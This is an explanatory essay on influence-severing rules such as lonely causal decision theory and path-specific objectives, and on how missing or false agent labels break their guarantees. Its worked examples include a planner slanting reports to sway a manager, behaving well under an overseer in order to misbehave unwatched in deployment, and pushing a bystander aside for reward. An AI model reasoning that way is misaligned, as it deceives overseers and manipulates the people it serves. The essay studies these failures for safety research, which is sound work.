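# Manipulation through nodes misclassified as non-agents

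## How influence-severing rules work and why they need agent labels

An influence-severing rule makes an AI system choose its actions as if some or all of their effects on other agents did not exist. Researchers have proposed such rules as a defence against manipulation, which here means choosing an action because it shifts a person's decision toward the system's goal by means the person would not endorse. Any system that plans ahead can have a reason to manipulate when its goal depends on a person's decision. A recommender gets more clicks from users whose tastes have become predictable, and a system that needs a budget does better if the budget holder hears only good news. Forbidding manipulation directly would require a definition of it that a program could apply, and nobody has one. An influence-severing rule needs no such definition because it removes the person's response from the system's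 calculation, so influencing that person, even by honest persuasion, gains the system nothing in its own plans.

An influence-severing rule operates on a causal model of the world, and it can protect people only if the model identifies which variables represent their decisions. An agent label marks a variable as representing an agent's decision. Designers may add the labels by hand, or a learning process may supply them, and either can get them wrong.

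### Causal graphs and the incentive to control

A causal graph is a diagram of variables (nodes) with arrows (links) from causes to their direct effects. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule by which it responds to its causes, usually with some randomness. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies AI systems using a kind of causal graph called a causal influence diagram. Decision nodes represent the system's choices, utility nodes represent the quantities it tries to maximise, and all other variables are structure nodes. The arrows never form a loop, and no arrow leaves a utility node. An arrow into a decision node means that the system can use that variable's value when it chooses.

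To evaluate an action in such a graph, a planner performs an intervention. It deletes the mechanism of the decision node, puts the chosen action in its place as a constant, lets the effects run forward along the arrows, and averages the resulting utility over chance. For a decision D and a utility U, the expected utility of action d is

EU(d) = Σ u × P(U = u | do(D = d)),

where the sum runs over the possible values u of the utility and "do" marks the intervention. Picking the action with the highest value is causal decision theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) condenses the theory into a slogan: choose the action with the best causal effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* draws the contrast with choosing an act because it would be evidence of a good outcome, whether or not it helps to bring that outcome about.

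Suppose a system writes either a plain or a slanted report on a project, and a manager reads it and approves or refuses a budget. Approval adds 10 to the system's utility and slanting subtracts 1. The manager approves with probability 0.4 after a plain report and 0.9 after a slanted one. The graph has three nodes: the report, the manager's decision and the utility. Arrows run from the report to the decision, from the decision to the utility, and directly from the report to the utility, since slanting lowers utility whatever the manager decides. Under ordinary causal planning, the plain report has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and the slanted report has 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so the system slants the report.

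Everitt and colleagues have a precise term for what is wrong here. A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can raise its utility by influencing that variable. Their formal definition uses a nested counterfactual: keep the system's actual decision in place everywhere else, but give the variable X the value it would have taken under some decision d. If this changes expected utility under every optimal policy, the incentive is present. In symbols, the condition is

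E[U with X set to X(d)] ≠ E[U].

In the budget example, the only optimal policy is to slant, which yields an expected utility of 8. If the report is still slanted, at a cost of 1, but the manager responds as if it were plain, the expected utility falls to 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. Because 3 differs from 8, the system has an instrumental control incentive over the manager's decision. The whole advantage of slanting comes from its effect on that decision.

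Often nobody knows the numbers, but a graphical test works without them. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. "Admits" means that some choice of mechanisms consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive. So if there is no such path, the incentive is ruled out whatever the numbers are, but finding one shows only that the incentive is possible, not how strong it is.

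Their example is a recommender that picks posts to maximise clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions and the opinions influence the clicks, so the opinions lie on a path from decision to utility. If the designers instead reward the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions, the path through the influenced opinions disappears, and so does the incentive to influence them. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but the change no longer increases the system's reward.

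That repair changes the objective for one application. An influence-severing rule is meant to achieve the same result in general by removing paths from the model the system uses to plan.

### Lonely causal decision theory

Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) is the rule that depends most directly on agent labels. Shimi and Hubinger (2021) proposed it in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* as a way to remove the incentive to deceive. An LCDT system plans like an ordinary causal planner, except that it first cuts the last link in every path from its current decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions. The procedure has four steps.

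1. Take the accurate causal graph of the situation, with agent labels on the nodes that represent agents' decisions.
2. Follow every path from the system's present decision to a labelled node, and cut the final arrow of each.
3. Fill the gap. A labelled node that has lost an incoming arrow still needs a value for that input, so the system uses a prior over its own decision, a fixed set of probabilities for its own actions, and averages the agent's behaviour over it.
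4. Choose the action with the highest expected utility in the graph that results.

Suppose the manager is labelled an agent and the prior gives each kind of report a probability of one half. The system cuts the arrow from the report to the manager and predicts approval with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, whichever report it writes. The plain report is now worth 6.5 and the slanted one 6.5 − 1 = 5.5, so the system writes the plain report.

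The location of the cut matters. If the graph had a separate node for the document, with an arrow from the system to the document and another from the document to the manager, the rule would remove only the second arrow. The system would still plan on the assumption that it determines what the document contains.

Koen Holtman, a researcher who commented at length on Shimi and Hubinger's post, describes the same procedure using two models. Model B describes, with reasonable accuracy, how the system interacts with its surroundings. Model C is a copy of B with links cut, which makes it deliberately wrong about how other agents will respond. The system works out the best action in C and carries it out in the real world. Holtman also connects the proposal to the incentive theory above, because turning B into C removes an instrumental control incentive over other agents' future actions.

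The cuts exist only while the system is choosing. Between decisions it can keep model B, learn from experience that managers respond to slanted reports, and predict their behaviour accurately. It can know that it influences people, but the rule keeps that knowledge out of the comparison between actions.

#### What the prior does

In the budget example, the prior has no effect on the choice. If the system assigns probability q to slanting, approval has probability 0.4 + 0.5q. The plain report is then worth 4 + 5q and the slanted one 3 + 5q, so the plain report is always worth 1 more. Shimi and Hubinger report that the prior has no effect in any of their test problems either. They say it can matter only if the system can influence some later variable by a route with no agent on it, and another agent downstream of the system influences that same variable.

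Both conditions hold in the budget example, through the cost of slanting, yet the choice does not change, because that cost is just added to the value of approval. This is no longer true if the system also decides, along with the report, whether to reserve a machine at a cost of 3, without the manager's knowledge. The reservation brings in 5 if the manager approves and nothing otherwise, so it pays only if approval is more likely than 0.6. With the 50/50 prior, the system predicts 0.65 and reserves the machine. But it also writes a plain report, after which the true probability is 0.4, so the reservation loses 1 on average. A prior that put all its weight on the plain report would have avoided the loss.

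Shimi and Hubinger say that it is not clear how to compute the prior. Holtman points out that the definition also leaves open whether the prior may take account of events before the decision. He suggests making this a setting that designers can tune to balance suppressing manipulation against effectiveness. The prior also affects whether the system starts long plans. An LCDT system that expects its later self to continue a project may take the first step, such as starting to build a factory, provided that the causal path from this step to the payoff does not run through an agent. If its prior is that it will do nothing after the present moment, the first step looks pointless to it.

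#### Why later decisions count as another agent's

Influence-severing rules cut a system off from its own future because deception usually takes more than one step. The system behaves well now, gains trust or position, and uses it later. One of Shimi and Hubinger's test problems has this form. A system must guess a person's action in each of many rounds. If it guesses wrongly in every round before the last, the person will copy the system in the final round, where the reward makes up for all the earlier failures. An ordinary causal planner therefore guesses wrongly on purpose in the earlier rounds. An LCDT system treats the final round as something it can't influence, so it gives its honest best guess each time.

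Another of their example problems concerns a system that cannot tell whether it is in training, with an overseer watching, or in deployment, with none. Misbehaving under the overseer earns 1 and ends the run, while misbehaving unwatched earns 4. An ordinary planner therefore has a reason to behave well some of the time to reach the larger reward. The LCDT system has cut its link to the overseer, so it calculates no benefit from behaving well in training and misbehaves at every point. Its designers want this result because the overseer then sees the problem. Hubinger said in the discussion under the post that LCDT does not aim to produce an aligned system, only one that misbehaves in deployment if and only if it misbehaves in training, so that developers can find and correct the fault.

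#### What the rule costs when the labels are right

Cutting every link to people removes good influence along with bad. An LCDT system cannot ask a person to open a door, because it plans as if the request would change nothing. If a person supplies the system's reward directly, every course of action scores the same, so the system has no basis for choosing. Holtman considers LCDT more promising when a sensor supplies the reward and the people nearby are bystanders. The system can then pursue its task with less reason to control or deceive them.

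A harder problem arises when an action changes what another agent is able to do. Joe Collman, another commenter, imagines an LCDT system that can burn a kite while somebody is flying it. Under the rule, the system must predict that the person will go on steering the kite left or right with the same probabilities as before. Collman objects that the system may then be 99% sure that the kite no longer exists and 80% sure that the person is still flying it. Holtman replies that a causal model always returns a score, in this case perhaps for a world in which the person mimes flying a kite, but he agrees that a strange model can produce poor or even dangerous actions. Hubinger accepted the strangeness. He and Shimi want to use LCDT for imitation, in which the system predicts what a trusted adviser would do and does the same, which doesn't require it to affect anyone. Their preferred adviser is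 HCH, a theoretical construction in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated copies of that person, who can consult further copies. Collman doubted that a system could simulate anything so elaborate without creating parts that should be labelled as agents, and the rule would then interfere with the simulation. Hubinger conceded that this was a real concern.

### Labelling state instead of agents

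LCDT protects an agent's decision as a whole. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, protect a chosen part of the state of the world, which may be smaller than a person, such as a user's political beliefs. They call a part of the state delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately acting on it can easily do harm. A path-specific objective is a training objective that ignores any effect of an action that passes through the delicate state.

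To compute it, the designer picks a default action. The system's candidate action a then receives the utility that would follow if the system took a while the delicate state Z developed as it would have done under the default action ā:

score(a) = U(a, Z(ā)), up to a constant.

Because Z(ā) does not vary with a, no path runs from the action through the delicate state to the score, so by the graphical test the system has no instrumental control incentive over that state. The default action, like the prior in LCDT, supplies values for the part of the model that the system may not treat as something it can influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest estimating those values by simulating how the delicate state would develop if the system followed some trusted policy, using a rule for how the state tends to develop by itself, or freezing it at its present value. The estimate must not depend on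 the system's action even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

In the budget example, a designer could mark the manager's decision as delicate and take the plain report as the default. Approval then has probability 0.4 in both calculations, so the plain report scores 4 and the slanted one 3. A designer could also protect only some aspects of a person. In a simulated recommender, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' preferences but left the system free to win users' loyalty, because they considered good service a fair way to earn it. LCDT doesn't allow this kind of selectivity. But being selective requires someone to decide which aspects of a person are off limits, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. They add that it is often unclear how to divide a real situation into variables.

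Both proposals have a precursor in Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, who formalised an idea of Chris Olah's. Let A be the system's action, B the channel to ignore, and C the outcome that matters. Taylor evaluates a distribution d′ over actions by letting B respond to an action drawn from the distribution d that the system actually uses, while C responds to that B and to a separate action drawn from d′:

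v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)), C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

A distribution d is optimal if no d′ scores higher than d itself. LCDT fixes its prior in advance, but here the stand-in for the system's behaviour has to match what the system does. In the budget example, this requirement removes the error about the manager. The plain report scores 1 higher whatever the probability of approval, so the system always reports plainly, and it correctly expects approval with probability 0.4.

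| Rule | Approval probability in the plan: plain / slanted | Value of plain report | Value of slanted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal planning | 0.4 / 0.9 | 4 | 8 |
| LCDT with a 50/50 prior | 0.65 / 0.65 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Path-specific objective, plain report as default | 0.4 / 0.4 | 4 | 3 |
| Taylor's rule | 0.4 / 0.4 | 4 | 3 |

Matching the stand-in to real behaviour does not always work. In Taylor's main example, a system can make 10 paperclips, which leads people to press its shutdown button, or shut down at once, in which case nobody presses it. Its utility rewards paperclips if the button is unpressed and shutting down if it is pressed. Neither action is stable, because each leads to a button state in which the other scores higher, and the system treats that state as given. With these payoffs, the only optimal distribution gives each action a probability of one half, and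 the system expects a utility of 5. Its actual utility is always 0, because people press the button whenever it makes paperclips and leave it unpressed whenever it shuts down. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor, instead makes the ignored variable independent of the action, but this also needs an implicit distribution over the system's own actions. Some assumption of this kind seems unavoidable, because other agents do respond to the system and the planner must replace the response it has cut.

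LCDT remains a theoretical proposal, and nobody appears to have built a system that runs on it. In April 2026, Arun's *Recursive forecasting* mentioned LCDT models only as one conceivable remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts, and added that such models have "their own problems". Researchers have tried path-specific objectives in small simulated environments. Developers who want a short-sighted system today have other methods. Google DeepMind's *MONA* (2025), for example, combines short-sighted optimisation with a far-sighted reward, and in experiments it prevented multi-step reward hacking that ordinary reinforcement learning produced. It restricts how far ahead the system optimises and needs no agent labels.

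### A guarantee with a condition attached

The argument for LCDT's safety is that if the causal graph is accurate and every agent's decision that the system can affect has an agent label, then a system that maximises expected utility after the cuts has no instrumental control incentive over any agent's decision. Such an incentive requires a path from the system's decision through the agent's decision to the utility, and the cuts remove the last link of every path from the system's decision to a labelled node. This graphical test applies to graphs with a single decision. The planning model has only one because the prior has turned all the other decisions, including the system's later ones, into chance variables.

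Removing the incentive to manipulate people does not guarantee that they will hear only the truth. In the budget example, the system reports plainly because slanting lowers its score by 1. If slanting had no effect on the score, the two reports would tie at 6.5. If slanting raised the score by 1, perhaps because the slanted version was quicker to write, the LCDT system would choose it, 7.5 against 6.5, and the manager would be misled just as effectively as before. This would not be manipulation under the definition used here, because the system would not have aimed to mislead anyone. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the side effects of behaviour without that incentive are unlikely to do harm, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability.

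The condition on the labels is the weaker point. Shimi and Hubinger say that LCDT depends on knowing which nodes are agents' decisions, and that "all its guarantees disappear if this condition is void". Their example is a model that represents a human as a set of mechanical parts, none of which is an agent by itself. Hubinger later argued that LCDT reduces the complexity of specifying myopia to the complexity of specifying agency. Myopia here means not planning around the further consequences of one's actions. The reduction doesn't make agency any easier to specify, but it is progress if agency is the easier of the two. Shimi and Hubinger had some hope of this, since a model that has learned from human writing may well already contain the concept of an agent.

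Holtman is less severe about imperfect labels, and expects that identifying only some of the agents would still suppress some forms of manipulation. The two views are compatible because the proof works one node at a time. Cutting the last links into the manager's decision removes the incentive to influence that decision, even if the manager's deputy is unlabelled. But without the deputy's label, the claim no longer holds for agents in general, and an overseer who does not know which labels are missing cannot tell which agents the rule still covers.

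Labels can be wrong in two ways. A missed agent, or false negative, is an agent whose node has no agent label. The rule doesn't cut the arrow into that node, so the system still takes its influence over that person into account when it plans. If the missed agent is the manager, the values return to 4 and 8 and the system slants its report. A false label, or false positive, is an agent label on a node that is not an agent. If the office printer has one, the system will plan as if nothing it sends could change what the printer does.

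## What happens when an agent is missed

If the manager in the budget example is not labeled as an agent, an LCDT system has no links to cut. The plain and slanted reports are again worth 4 and 8, so the system chooses the slanted one, as an ordinary causal planner would.

Nothing in the system's performance would alert a developer to this. The planning model is more accurate without the label, because LCDT mispredicts labelled agents by design. The system also earns more by slanting the report, 8 on average, than the 4 it would earn from the plain report it would write with the label. If a system learns its labels through training that rewards performance, that training favours dropping this one.

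### How much value runs through the missed agent

Most systems will deal with many people, and a modeller will probably label most of them. Suppose two managers each control half the budget, so each approval is worth 5. Both read the same report and respond to it as the single manager did, but only one has a label.

With the 50/50 prior, the system expects the labelled manager to approve with probability 0.65 whatever it writes, which adds 3.25 to the value of either report. It predicts the missed manager's response correctly, so the totals are

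plain: 3.25 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.25

slanted: 3.25 + 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 6.75.

The system still slants its report, just as it would with no labels at all, even though half the labels are right. The labelled manager doesn't benefit from the label, because both managers receive the same slanted report. The system planned on 6.75 but receives 8, because the labelled manager actually approves with probability 0.9.

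The same calculation works for any division of the budget. Let w be the share of the total value that flows through missed agents. Slanting raises their probability of approval by 0.5, which is worth 0.5 × 10w = 5w to the system, and it costs 1. The labelled managers add the same amount to both reports, so they drop out of the comparison, and so does the prior. Slanting pays when

5w > 1, that is, when w > 0.2.

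Everyone gets a plain report when missed agents hold 19% of the value, but a slanted one when they hold 21%. The managers would notice no change if the missed agents' share fell from 100% to 21%.

The figure of 0.2 belongs to this example. If a manipulation costs c, raises the probability of a favourable decision by Δ, and the decisions are worth V in total, the threshold is

w = c / (V × Δ).

If the penalty for slanting were 3, the system would slant only when missed agents controlled more than 60% of the value. With a penalty of 0.1, the threshold would be 2%, and with no penalty, the system would slant whenever a missed agent had any influence on the outcome. A capable planner compares many possible actions, so the relevant threshold is set by the lowest-penalty effective manipulation it can find. The threshold also depends on how easily the missed people can be swayed, and a later section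 covers the evidence that trained systems find the susceptible ones.

The share w counts only value that reaches the utility without passing through a labelled agent. Suppose a missed deputy summarises the report for a labelled manager, who makes the whole decision. LCDT cuts the last link in the path, from the deputy to the manager, so w is zero and the system reports plainly. Misleading the deputy would gain it nothing in its own plans. If the deputy can also approve 3 of the 10 directly, w becomes 0.3 and the system slants the report.

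Dividing the value into shares doesn't work when the outcome depends on a combination of decisions. If the budget needs both managers' signatures and is worth 10 only with both, all of the value passes through each manager. Assuming that they decide independently, the system holds the labelled manager's probability of signing at 0.65 and values the plain report at 10 × 0.65 × 0.4 = 2.6 and the slanted one at 10 × 0.65 × 0.9 − 1 = 4.85. It therefore slants the report, even though a labelled manager can veto the budget. In such cases, the modeller has to compute the gain directly, with every labelled agent fixed at its predicted behaviour.

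### Testing Holtman's defence of imperfect labels

Holtman expects even imperfect labels to suppress some manipulation, so he concludes in his comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* that the rule could be useful with learned causal models that are somewhat opaque. The threshold lets us identify when the rule would be useful with such models.

He is right when the missed agents carry too little value to offset the penalty for manipulation, or when the system must manipulate people one at a time. Suppose the two managers receive separate reports, and slanting each one carries a penalty of 0.5. Slanting the labelled manager's report lowers its value from 3.25 to 2.75, so the system writes that one plainly. Slanting the missed manager's report raises its value from 2 to 4, so the system slants it. The label protects the manager who has it, and the system manipulates one person instead of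 two.

The closest thing to an experiment on partial labels also supports him. Farquhar and colleagues tested their path-specific objective in an existing simulation of a recommender. The objective covered users' preferences but not their loyalty. Over 100 runs, preferences drifted more slowly than without the objective, while loyalty changed at about the same rate. Leaving loyalty out therefore did not undo the protection for preferences. But both variables described the same simulated users, and the experiment did not include a second person whom the designers had overlooked.

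His defence fails when one action reaches everybody, as with the shared report, or when a single missed person stands between the system and most of its reward. Holtman considers LCDT most promising when a sensor supplies the reward and the people nearby are only bystanders, but a second experiment by Farquhar and colleagues suggests that missing a bystander is not a small error. In it, a simulated agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river.

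When the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the agent goes the long way and earns a reward of 1. If nobody marks it, the agent has the ordinary objective, so it pushes the person in and earns 10. The person supplies no reward and has no part in the task, yet nine-tenths of the available reward depends on moving them. Whether a bystander's label matters depends on what the system could gain by changing what that person does or where they are, and their formal role in the task is a poor guide to that.

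### When the missed agent is an overseer

The system may manipulate a bystander who is misclassified as a non-agent. Missing an overseer can also deprive developers of the evidence they would use to find every other fault. Hubinger argues for LCDT on the grounds that faults in deployment will also show up in training. This argument requires the system to ignore its effect on the overseer, so the overseer must be labeled as an agent.

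Shimi and Hubinger call the training-and-deployment example from the previous section the (N,M)-Deception problem. It has N training rounds followed by M deployment rounds, and the system forgets earlier rounds. Misbehaving earns 1 in training and 4 in deployment, and a system that behaves well throughout gets 0.

Take one round of each kind, and let p be the probability that the system misbehaves in any given round. It misbehaves under the overseer with probability p. With probability 1 − p it gets through to deployment, where it again misbehaves with probability p. Its expected utility is

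p × 1 + (1 − p) × p × 4 = 5p − 4p².

This is highest at p = 5/8, where it equals about 1.56, while always misbehaving would yield only 1. An ordinary causal planner that can randomise therefore behaves well in front of the overseer in three-eighths of runs, and in five-eighths of those it then misbehaves unwatched.

Shimi and Hubinger write that most analyses give the probability of misbehaving as 1/3, but that number comes from a problem with different payoffs. They adapted their deception problem from the absent-minded driver, a puzzle about a motorist who cannot remember whether he has passed the first of two identical exits. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) give the value of continuing with probability p as p² + 4p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 2/3,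 so the driver should exit with probability 1/3. The deception problem swaps the 0 and the 1, which makes stopping early more attractive.

Theorists disagree about how the driver should reason once he is on the road. Piccione and Rubinstein also describe an approach in which he continues with probability 4/9, while *Rational updating at the crossroads* (Milano and Perea, 2024) gives a probability of about 0.53. Applied to the deception payoffs, these two methods give a probability of misbehaving of 3/4 and about 0.68, respectively. None of the answers is 1, so the correction doesn't overturn the original conclusion that an ordinary causal planner will sometimes pass training and misbehave later.

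With more rounds, the danger depends on the balance between training and deployment. Writing r for 1 − p, the expected utility is

1 + 3r^N − 4r^(N+M),

and it is highest when r^M = 3N / (4(N + M)).

| Training rounds | Deployment rounds | Chance of misbehaving in each round | Runs that pass training | Runs with unwatched misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 38% | 23% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.318 | 2% | 0.7% |
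| 10 | 10 | 0.093 | 38% | 23% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.026 | 76% | 71% |

Shimi and Hubinger suggest that the probability of misbehaving might approach 1 when deployment rounds greatly outnumber training rounds. But with their payoffs, the probability approaches 0 if the planner chooses one rate of misbehavior for the whole run. The planner has so many later chances to misbehave that it can be very patient, which gets it past the overseer.

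If an LCDT system's overseer is labelled as an agent, the system avoids this, because it expects no benefit from behaving well in training. Since it cannot tell the rounds apart, it misbehaves in the first one, and the overseer sees the misbehavior.

If the overseer loses its agent label, the rule still cuts the system's links to its own later decisions, so the system predicts its later behaviour from the prior over its own decision. Let q be the probability of misbehaving in that prior. Misbehaving in the training round earns 1. Behaving well keeps the run going, and the system can now count this as an effect of its action. It then expects 4q from the deployment round. With a 50/50 prior, the system expects 2 from behaving well and 1 from misbehaving, so it behaves well. An LCDT system reasons the same way when it starts a factory that it expects its later self to finish.

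The system's behaviour then depends on whether it can tell training from deployment. If it can, it behaves well in training and misbehaves in deployment, which is the deception that LCDT was designed to prevent. If it can't, it has to weigh the gain from passing training against the chance that it is already in deployment. With the 50/50 prior, it puts the probability of being in training at two-thirds, which makes misbehaving worth 2 and behaving well worth 1.33. The system therefore misbehaves and the overseer still sees it, but only because of the prior. If q were above 5/8, behaving well would score higher.

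One variant that Shimi and Hubinger rejected has a similar gap. It lets the system's influence pass through one other decision before the cuts begin, which leaves the link to the overseer intact. They report that this variant does not always misbehave in the deception problem, because it takes its effect on the overseer into account. It also deceives in their repeated guessing game.

Even an overseer labelled as an agent gives less assurance if the system can recognise training. The system then rates good and bad behaviour in training as equal, because it predicts that neither will change anything, and the rule has no tie-breaker. The expectation that faults will show up in training therefore depends on both the label and the system's uncertainty about whether it is in training.

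The overseer may also be a non-agent, such as a short script that checks each action and stops the run if it finds a violation. A modeller who labels only agents will correctly leave the script unlabelled, and the system will plan around it. A commenter on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* raised a version of this problem, in which a hostile agent simulates 1,000 copies of the LCDT system and rewards them through a simple function that checks their actions. The commenter wrote that such a function "surely wouldn't count as an agent", and the same gap could make the system far-sighted again in the deception problem. Developers who want faults to show up in training would therefore have to label every part of the oversight process as an agent, even the parts that are not, and accept the drawbacks of those deliberate false labels.

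### When the person checking the design misses an agent

Researchers also draw causal graphs to check a design for bad incentives before anyone builds it. If a graph fails to label an agent as one, an unsafe system can look safe. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) analyses such a case in response to a doubt the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised about incentive analysis.

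The case concerns actor-critic learning, a common reinforcement learning design with two components. In the one-step version, the critic scores every available action by predicting the reward that action would bring. The actor chooses an action A, aiming for the highest score. The action changes the state S of the environment, and the state determines the reward R. If Y is the score of the chosen action, the actor's utility is Y and the critic's is −(R − Y)², so the critic does best when its prediction is accurate.

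Neither the actor nor the critic has the reward as its utility, but together they pursue it and adapt their behaviour to whatever produces it. Suppose that leaving the environment alone brings a reward of 1 and tampering with it brings 3. A critic that has seen the results of both actions scores them 1 and 3, and the actor tampers. If the environment changes so that tampering brings 0, the critic lowers its score for tampering and the actor stops.

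The mistaken graph labels the critic as an agent but treats the actor's choice as an ordinary variable. One chain of arrows runs from the critic's scores to the predicted reward Y and then to the critic's utility. Another runs from the action to the state, the reward, and the same utility. The actor responds to the critic by changing its policy, but the policy is a mechanism and the graph shows only the variables that mechanisms govern, so no arrow connects the scores to the action. As a result, no path from the critic's scores to its utility passes through the state or the reward. By the graphical test of Everitt and colleagues, the system therefore has no instrumental control incentive over either of them. Kenton and colleagues reject that conclusion because, in any practical sense, the system is trying to influence both.

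The test works as proved, but it measures what a single decision-maker could gain while everything else follows fixed rules, and the actor's rule is not fixed. A comparable mistake would be to study an office's forecaster, who is paid for accuracy, and conclude that no one in the office cares about results, without noticing the manager who always picks the option with the best forecast.

#### Two ways to repair the graph

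The correct detailed graph labels both components as agents and gives each its own utility. This removes the false reassurance but does not reveal the incentive, because the test covers only graphs with one decision. Applying the test to each agent separately does not help, because neither agent's path to its utility passes through the state. The actor's path runs straight from the action to the predicted reward. Kenton and colleagues say that researchers would need a new concept of incentive for systems with several agents that captures the joint influence of the actor and critic. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) likewise describes existing incentive analysis as limited to a single agent making a single decision, and calls the extension to many agents an important next step.

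The other repair is to use a less detailed diagram that leaves out the critic and its predictions and treats the whole system as one agent. Arrows run from the action to the state and from the state to the reward, which becomes the agent's utility. The state now lies on the path from decision to utility, and the test correctly finds an incentive to control both the state and the reward.

Kenton and colleagues presented this coarser graph as an accurate description of the same system but did not show why it was legitimate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) supplied the proof in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They require the two models to agree under intervention. If someone changes mechanisms in the detailed model and translates the outcome into the coarse model's terms, the result must match the coarse model's prediction for the translated change. They also require every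 setting of the coarse mechanisms to correspond to some setting of the detailed ones. The one-agent graph meets both conditions, and its single agent responds to every change as a maximiser of the reward would.

A modeller can acceptably label an actor-critic system with two agents or with one. The mistaken graph fits neither option because it keeps the detail of the two-agent version but labels only one of the agents. A modeller who has separated a system into components has to check each one for agency, even if one already has a label.

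#### A warning sign for missed agents

Kenton and colleagues generalize from their examples that an incentive analysis based on the graph alone is trustworthy only if no mechanism outside the labelled decisions responds to other mechanisms. The actor in the mistaken graph violates this condition because its policy changes when the critic's scoring changes. An unlabelled node whose rule adapts in this way may well be a missed agent.

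The condition also weakens a reassurance from the previous section, although no agent is missed there. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted from a model of users' original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the result depends on how the designers obtain the predictions. If they train the model on past users' clicks, as is common, the predictions already reflect how people react to recommended posts. When those reactions change, the predicted clicks change too, and the recommender's policy adapts to how its posts influence people. The graph is the same whether or not the designers train the model this way.

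To use the warning sign, a modeller has to decide which variables count as mechanisms, and that choice can determine whether they find an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives an example in which the method from *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in a model with some variables marked as mechanisms, but not in a model with the same causal structure and no such marks.

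## What happens when a non-agent is labelled as an agent

Labelling a node as an agent stops the system from planning to influence it. A modeller who worries about failing to label a person can label more nodes, but if one of them is a thermostat or a piece of software, the system loses a useful ability and no person gains any protection. Correct labels also remove abilities, so the loss from a mistaken label is easier to judge when compared with the loss from correct ones.

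### What correct labels cost

Shimi and Hubinger try LCDT on two versions of a task in which the system picks one of two answers and earns 1 for approval. In one version, a formula compares the answer with the right one. LCDT has no links to cut, so the system answers correctly, as an ordinary causal planner would. In the other version, a human reads the answer and approves it only if it is right. LCDT cuts the link to the human, and with a 50/50 prior the system expects approval with probability 0.5 whichever answer it gives. Even if it knows which answer is right, this knowledge doesn't affect its choice.

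Anything else that affects the score then breaks the tie. If the right answer takes slightly longer to write, and this lowers the score by 0.01, the system gives the wrong one. For the same reason, an LCDT system will not ask a person to open a door if asking takes any effort.

How much the system loses depends largely on where its reward comes from. In his comment on *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Holtman writes that if a labelled person hands out the reward, the system stops responding to it and has no economic use. If an unlabelled sensor supplies the reward instead, the system may perform very well, but it still loses some, and potentially all, of its ability to predict how its actions will change what labelled bystanders do.

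*MONA* keeps human rewards usable by limiting how far ahead a system has an incentive to influence things, instead of limiting its influence over agents. Under its theorem, a MONA system has a control incentive over the state its action produces and over the reward and approval for that step, but not over later states or rewards. An overseer's approval can therefore still guide the system, but the system can also gain by swaying the overseer within a single step, which LCDT would rule out.

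Labelling the system's own later decisions as agents has a less obvious drawback. An LCDT system can start a factory for its later self to finish, but it assigns no value to learning something for its later self to use. Suppose that looking up a fact now would improve a choice the system makes in an hour. The path from the fact to the payoff runs through the later choice, where LCDT cuts it, so the system treats the research as worthless. A commenter raised a related concern, that capable reasoning takes many steps and includes gathering background knowledge. Shimi accepted this as a problem for any LCDT system that has to solve problems directly.

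These losses come with protection for people. In the ice cream simulation by Farquhar and colleagues, the agent lost nine-tenths of its reward when the person on the path was protected. In their recommender, by contrast, protecting users' preferences did not meaningfully reduce accuracy and added less than 15% to training time.

A system can still observe the present state of whatever it protects. The ice cream agent would not plan to move the person, but when it acted at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident. It could then see where the person was and took the short path, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43.

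### What a false label costs

A false label causes the same kind of loss and protects nobody. Suppose a system has to deliver a report on whether a program works, and a correct report is worth 10. It can first run a test suite, a collection of automatic checks, at a cost of 1. This raises the chance of a correct report from 0.6 to 0.95. A script copies the results into the report, so none of the system's later decisions lies on the path. With an accurate model, the two options are worth

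run the tests: 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5

skip them: 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Now suppose the modeller gives the suite an agent label, perhaps because it reads code and passes judgement on it, as a human reviewer would. LCDT cuts the link from the system's decision to the suite. With a 50/50 prior, the system puts the chance of a correct report at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775, whatever it does:

run the tests: 7.75 − 1 = 6.75

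skip them: 7.75.

The system skips the tests. On average it receives 6, which is 2.5 less than it could have received and 1.75 less than it predicted.

A better prior would not help. If the system assigns probability q to running the tests, the scores for running and skipping both include the same 10 × (0.6 + 0.35q), and running still subtracts 1. Even a system that is certain it will run the tests would therefore skip them. A path-specific objective that treats the suite as delicate leads to the same choice. Skipping scores 6 and running scores 5 if the default action is to skip, and they score 9.5 and 8.5 if the default is to run.

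For any tool that costs c to use and raises the chance of an outcome worth V by Δ, an accurate planner uses the tool when VΔ is greater than c. A planner with a false label on the tool never uses it, so the label loses

VΔ − c

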